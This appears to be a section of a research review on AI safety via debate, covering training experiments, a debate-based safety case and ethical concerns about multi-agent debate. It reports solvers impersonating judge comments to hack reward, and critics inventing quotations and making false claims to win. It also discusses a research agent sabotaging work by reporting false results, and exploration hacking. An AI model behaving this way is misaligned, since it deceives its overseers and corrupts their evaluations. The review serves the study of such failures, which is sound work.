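Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but this is only two percentage points. The more important difference appeared later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert text that posed as the judge's own comments, which appeared in about 90% of solutions after 30% of the training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed correct for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters when no answer key exists, because nobody can then tell when to stop training.

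Part of the difference may simply reflect slower learning. Kenton and colleagues trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch of examples taught it to solve problems. A solver that learns more slowly may also take longer to discover how to fool the judge. Slower learning less obviously explains the higher peak, or why the solver's impersonation trick did not appear late in debate training.

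In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Debate then helped more, and adding a rebuttal by the solver helped further. Training with the weak judge and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

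### What the critic learned

The solver's answers improved, but the critic did not become honest. In trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. They therefore limited critiques to 50–150 words, which kept the game balanced but could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

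Even with the limit, the critic's behaviour followed its reward rather than its instructions. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and also quibbled about the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

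In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately, but when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Honest persuasion was thus harder to learn than recognising the right verdict.

Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, found a sharper form of the same conflict. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from the MATH benchmark, again with one role as solver and one as critic. Solutions became more accurate, and with a much weaker judge, training with a critic improved them more than training without one. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in its final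 turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These are early results from one set of runs, and the model could already solve most of the problems.

Training can improve the solver even while the judge gets worse. If a judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded. The improvement stops if the judge rejects everything, because right and wrong solutions then get the same reward. A rising score for the solver therefore does not by itself show that honest arguments are winning.

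It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic that did not learn was no better than using the judge alone. Gould and colleagues, whom they cite, imitated training by sampling several responses and keeping the best. They found that a critic helped, but optimising the critic as well added little. Sampling can only select arguments that a model already produces, so it may miss what a critic would learn through longer training.

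None of these experiments used the rules of prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under those rules on long texts with answers that a program could verify. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report that the incentives went wrong. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees good behaviour only at equilibrium, but it suggests that ordinary training may not reach equilibrium.

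### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their case rests on four claims:

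1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game, close to the best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use.
4. The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

They do not think the case would be strong today, and the training experiments since then have filled only some of its gaps.

For the first claim, Kenton and colleagues offer partial evidence. They matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against one another. After about 40% of the training, later versions no longer consistently beat earlier ones, so the game had roughly settled, though perhaps on a poor style of play. A capable model could also avoid certain strong arguments on purpose so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way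 to rule it out. Kenton and colleagues did find that rewards overrode a prompt telling the solver to give wrong answers. But this is a mild test, because a model with a hidden goal might resist training in a way that a prompted model does not.

The second claim requires three things: a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, arguments that are stable, and a judge without serious systematic errors. The corrected theorem gives good theoretical support for the first. Nobody has shown that arguments about AI research are usually stable, and Buhl and colleagues left that part of their evidence blank. Most of the evidence on judges suggests that the third requirement is not met, since both people and models have biases that a debater can exploit. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is promising, may also be hard to defend step by step. Finally, prover-estimator debate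 does not prevent a debater from using a word in different senses in different subclaims.

The measured error rates are also high. Even at its best, Kenton and colleagues' solver got one problem in four wrong. Many of these errors probably reflect limited mathematical ability rather than dishonesty, but the safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers, so they still count.

Buhl and colleagues would support the third claim by continuing to train the agent through debate during deployment. The closest evidence is that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak as training continued. But the test problems came from the same source as the training problems, whereas a deployed agent would face new kinds of tasks.

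The fourth claim depends more on the setting than on debate. If 1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, that is 100 bad actions, and the safety case assumes the worst about how they might combine. Buhl and colleagues would therefore run the agent in a data centre without an outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then reset everything. Its final report would have to pass several debates in a row. These limits make the claim plausible for this kind of work, although repeated debates offer little protection if the judge makes the same mistake each time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment, unlike those in established safety-critical industries, don't adequately address hazards over a system's whole life. A research agent's tasks and access are likely to change, and errors that are tolerable at first may not remain so.

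## Ethical concerns about debate between models

A debate can produce accurate answers and still do harm, for instance by favouring one group of people over another or by misleading its readers. Researchers have measured several such effects, but mostly in chats and games between models rather than in debates. The concerns about responsibility and misplaced trust are based more on argument than on measurement.

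### Bias that tests of single models miss

Researchers often test models for political bias with questionnaires. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, found that such tests can miss a bias that appears in conversation. They told two copies of a model to hold the same strong view on a topic in US politics, such as gun control, and let them exchange 20 messages. Neither agent received an opposing argument, so neither had a reason to change its stance. Another model then classified the stance of each message.

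All nine models drifted on some topics, mostly from conservative positions to liberal ones. When copies of a Mixtral model played conservatives discussing climate change, at least one agent took the liberal side at some point in 92% of conversations. But when the researchers gave agents in the same roles a questionnaire, most models stayed in character.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The questionnaire score is an average of ten answers, while the conversation score uses the most extreme message in each chat. An agent that slips out of its role in only 5% of messages would do so at least once in 64% of 20-message chats. After each message, a program updated the agent's instructions to match its latest stance, so a single slip or misclassification could affect the rest of the chat. A second classifier confirmed the liberal drift in the Mixtral chats, but it also found conservative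 drift in 30% of the chats between liberal agents, where the first had found none. The main direction of the drift is therefore more certain than its size.

The agents in these chats agreed from the start and had no question to answer, so the chats were not debates. The result matters most for debates with assigned sides, where an agent that drifts from its assigned view towards the model's usual one gives the judge a weak case for its side. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) found a similar drift in simulated political debates. Retraining the model to favour a different view shifted the agents' behaviour, which suggests that the model's own leaning causes the drift. In the two-agent discussions of *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, the model's leaning on the topic explained more of the opinion changes than any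 other factor, though the partner's messages had a relatively larger influence in the more capable models.

A group can also settle on something its members did not prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents from a larger group each choose one of two words at the same time. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent's prompt lists only its last five encounters. Copies of GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72% and groups of a hundred 98%. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

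The game also differs from a debate because it rewards agents for matching and neither word is correct, whereas a debate question usually has an answer that evidence can support. Flint and colleagues stress that they measured a mismatch between individuals and groups, not a departure from human values. When agents gave short reasons for their choices, bias grew with group size in the same way. The study is good evidence that tests of one agent can't predict a group's behaviour, but it is a weak basis for estimating the direction or size of bias in a debate between three agents.

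Madigan, a researcher at the Visa-owned company Featurespace, describes experiments in which teams drawn from ten models debated cases about people's income and credit risk. The researchers compared how accurate the decisions were for different groups, such as men and women. Debate sometimes made the decisions more biased than those of single agents and sometimes less.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied debates about which of two answers is better. One model gave a verdict, a critic challenged it, and the first model could then revise it. The researchers repeated each debate after swapping the order of the answers or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them. Neither change should affect the verdict. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same when a version of Qwen judged.

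| Critic | Order swapped: before debate / after one round / after three (%) | Popularity claim: before debate / after one round / after three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 77.2 / 69.6 / 70.2 | 72.8 / 68.7 / 68.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2 / 62.1 / 64.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.2 / 75.4 / 75.4 | 72.8 / 72.1 / 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 / 59.4 / 61.7 | 72.8 / 64.2 / 67.5 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their results show only that it made the judge less consistent. Their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes that happen by chance, and their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. A judge that read several independent verdicts, with no debate, was about as consistent as a single judge, or more so. The biases they studied are biases in grading, not prejudices against groups of people.

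Changing how the models debate may reduce bias. *When Debate Fails: Bias Reinforcement in Large Language Models* reports that varying the prompts to bring out different viewpoints reduced bias in strategic decisions, but this result, too, provides little evidence about social bias.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Three doctors who reach the same diagnosis separately give a patient good reason to trust it. Three agents that agree after a debate may look equally convincing. Suppose a medical question has two possible answers and each agent is right 80% of the time. If the agents answer independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

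0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5%

If the models always give the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that the answer is right remains 80%. If they always match on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, it is 86% when they agree.

Debate makes agreement harder to interpret because it can turn a split between models into unanimity even on a wrong answer, as in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn of "dangerous false consensus" when agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Their guide for organisations identifies ways agent teams can fail, but leaves each user to assess how severe the consequences would be.

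In tests on Japanese statutes by Nguyen and colleagues, copies of Qwen3-32B that debated until they reached a consensus did slightly worse than a single copy, so a lawyer would have been wrong to trust the debating copies more.

There is only indirect evidence on whether people trust models too much when the models agree. Jiang and colleagues found that a weak model judge accepted nearly every answer on which two stronger models agreed, including many wrong ones. That judge could rarely have worked out the answers itself, whereas a doctor can check an answer by ordering another test. Carro and colleagues found that a single consultant made human judges more confident but not more accurate. This doesn't show that people trust three agreeing agents more than one. A direct test would be to show doctors or lawyers the same wrong answer, sometimes from one agent and sometimes from a panel.

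Agreement can still be informative, since Tang and colleagues found less uncertainty in successful debates than in failed ones. A system could give users more of this information by reporting how many agents agreed before they read one another's answers. But if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, even that number would make an answer seem better supported than it is.

### Whether exchanges between models narrow the range of ideas

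If models talk mainly to other models, their conversations may cover fewer and fewer ideas. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three agents chat without a topic or task. In the main experiment, each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, held three conversations of 1,000 rounds. The researchers turned every ten rounds of text into an embedding, *e*, and measured how far the conversation had moved from its start:

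distance = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*₁)

The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged only 0.19. The agents kept using new words but stayed close to the meanings they had started with.

Thirteen kinds of intervention failed to fix this reliably. Neither mixing different models nor reducing their tendency to agree helped. Raising the randomness of Phi-4's output from the lowest setting to the highest made its vocabulary about 36 times as large, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training for variety made conversations differ more from one another, but only because each broke down into its own kind of nonsense.

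The study provides little evidence about ordinary debates, which have a topic, often last two to five rounds and are supposed to converge. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off similarly, so the narrowing doesn't require several agents. A small distance from the start can also mean that a conversation stayed on topic.

On matched topics, people's discussions on Reddit scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations on a measure of the range of meanings expressed. In the topic-free chats, the models' score on that measure fell by only 0.02 from the early phase to the late one. The two analyses divided the text differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the models' range was narrow from the beginning and that long interaction reduced it only a little further.

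Other kinds of interaction can drive views apart. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that interacted freely in a simulated social network, rather than a debate, formed opposing political camps. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions were between agents with similar opinions. Two hostile camps are not the kind of variety that critics of flattening want, but the result shows that groups of models don't always converge on one view.

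In short discussions, current models may keep the views they started with. In Qian's discussions of political and social questions, agents rarely changed their first choices. If so, the range of values in a debate depends mainly on who takes part. Liu, Song and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, where agents debated 131 moral dilemmas in personal relationships. They gave the agents personas that differed in traits such as age, country, social class and ideology, and these traits affected the agents' first positions and the outcomes. A designer can therefore choose personas to bring in more points of view, but that choice can also steer the result.

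### Debaters that persuade instead of inform

Judged debate asks models to persuade people, which they can do without good evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* provides the most direct sign of harm. The debater that exploited a bias won over most of the human judges, and most judges failed to identify that debater afterwards, even though the questionnaire defined biased behaviour and described the four types used in the study. The researchers had planted the biased arguments, so the study shows that such arguments work but doesn't measure how often a model would use them unprompted. Training that rewards winning could make them more common, as the invented quotations in Kenton and colleagues' experiments suggest.

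Models may also tell a judge what he or she wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models could choose which side to defend. They often switched sides when the prompt described a judge whose views conflicted with their earlier answer, but rarely did so without such a description. The GPT models switched more often in debate than in consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite, so having an opponent doesn't reliably prevent switching. Assigning the sides would prevent it, though a debater could still tailor its arguments to the judge.

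There is also evidence that hearing both sides protects people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people who read a debate about COVID-19 claims judged them about equally well whether their earlier beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Compared with consultancy, debate improved accuracy by about 15% among people with mainstream beliefs and 5% among sceptics. However, earlier beliefs did not matter significantly less in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.13).

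Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, used an eye tracker to study how 40 people at a university read about controversial topics, such as abortion and space colonies. One system listed arguments for and against side by side. The other staged a debate between GPT-4 personas, which users could edit or replace. The personas represented different perspectives, but no judge or vote decided the outcome. To measure openness to opposing views, the researchers calculated

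ratio = (*F*ₒ / *N*ₒ) / (*F*ₒ / *N*ₒ + *F*ₐ / *N*ₐ)

Here *F*ₒ is the time spent looking at arguments that oppose the reader's view, *N*ₒ is the number of personas making them, and *F*ₐ and *N*ₐ are the same quantities for arguments that agree with it. A reader who spends 60 seconds on two opposing personas and 40 seconds on one agreeing persona scores 30 / (30 + 40), or 0.43. A score below 0.5 means the reader favoured the agreeing side.

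The first version of the paper reported that the debates reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A 2025 version, based on a complete reanalysis, found no significant shift in attention or beliefs compared with the list, though it found some protection against bias. This is mildly reassuring about manipulation, but nobody had trained the personas to win. The list also presented both sides, so the study didn't test how a debate compares with a one-sided source. Shi and colleagues left out a feature that would have based the arguments on web sources, because it slowed the system down. Even a balanced debate can misinform readers if the personas make up facts.

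### Who answers for the decision

Suppose a bank has three agents debate a loan application. Two would approve it at first, but the third raises a doubt and all three end up rejecting it. The applicant may reasonably ask who made the decision and why.

Reid and colleagues argue that delegating decisions to networks of agents leaves people fewer opportunities for direct oversight and may create gaps in governance between the agents. They reason from how such systems work rather than from measurements. They consider only systems in which one organisation controls all the agents. Responsibility is fairly clear in that case, because that organisation chose the models, the number of agents and the rule for reaching a decision. If the agents belonged to different companies, no single organisation would have made all those choices.

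The findings on group size strengthen the case for holding the operator responsible. Andrea Baronchelli, senior author of the naming-game study, argues in a university news release by Quadir that developers should test a range of group sizes because behaviour can change with size. An operator that tested one agent and then deployed ten could not assume that the test still applied.

Explaining the decision is harder. A debate transcript gives an auditor more to examine than a verdict alone, but the reasons in it may not be what changed the agents' answers. Hao and colleagues found that agents sometimes adopt a peer's answer without seeing any reasons for it. In the bank's debate, the first two agents might switch to rejection only because another agent disagreed, then write a plausible argument for it. To check for this, the bank would need to keep the agents' first answers and rerun the case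 without the exchange.
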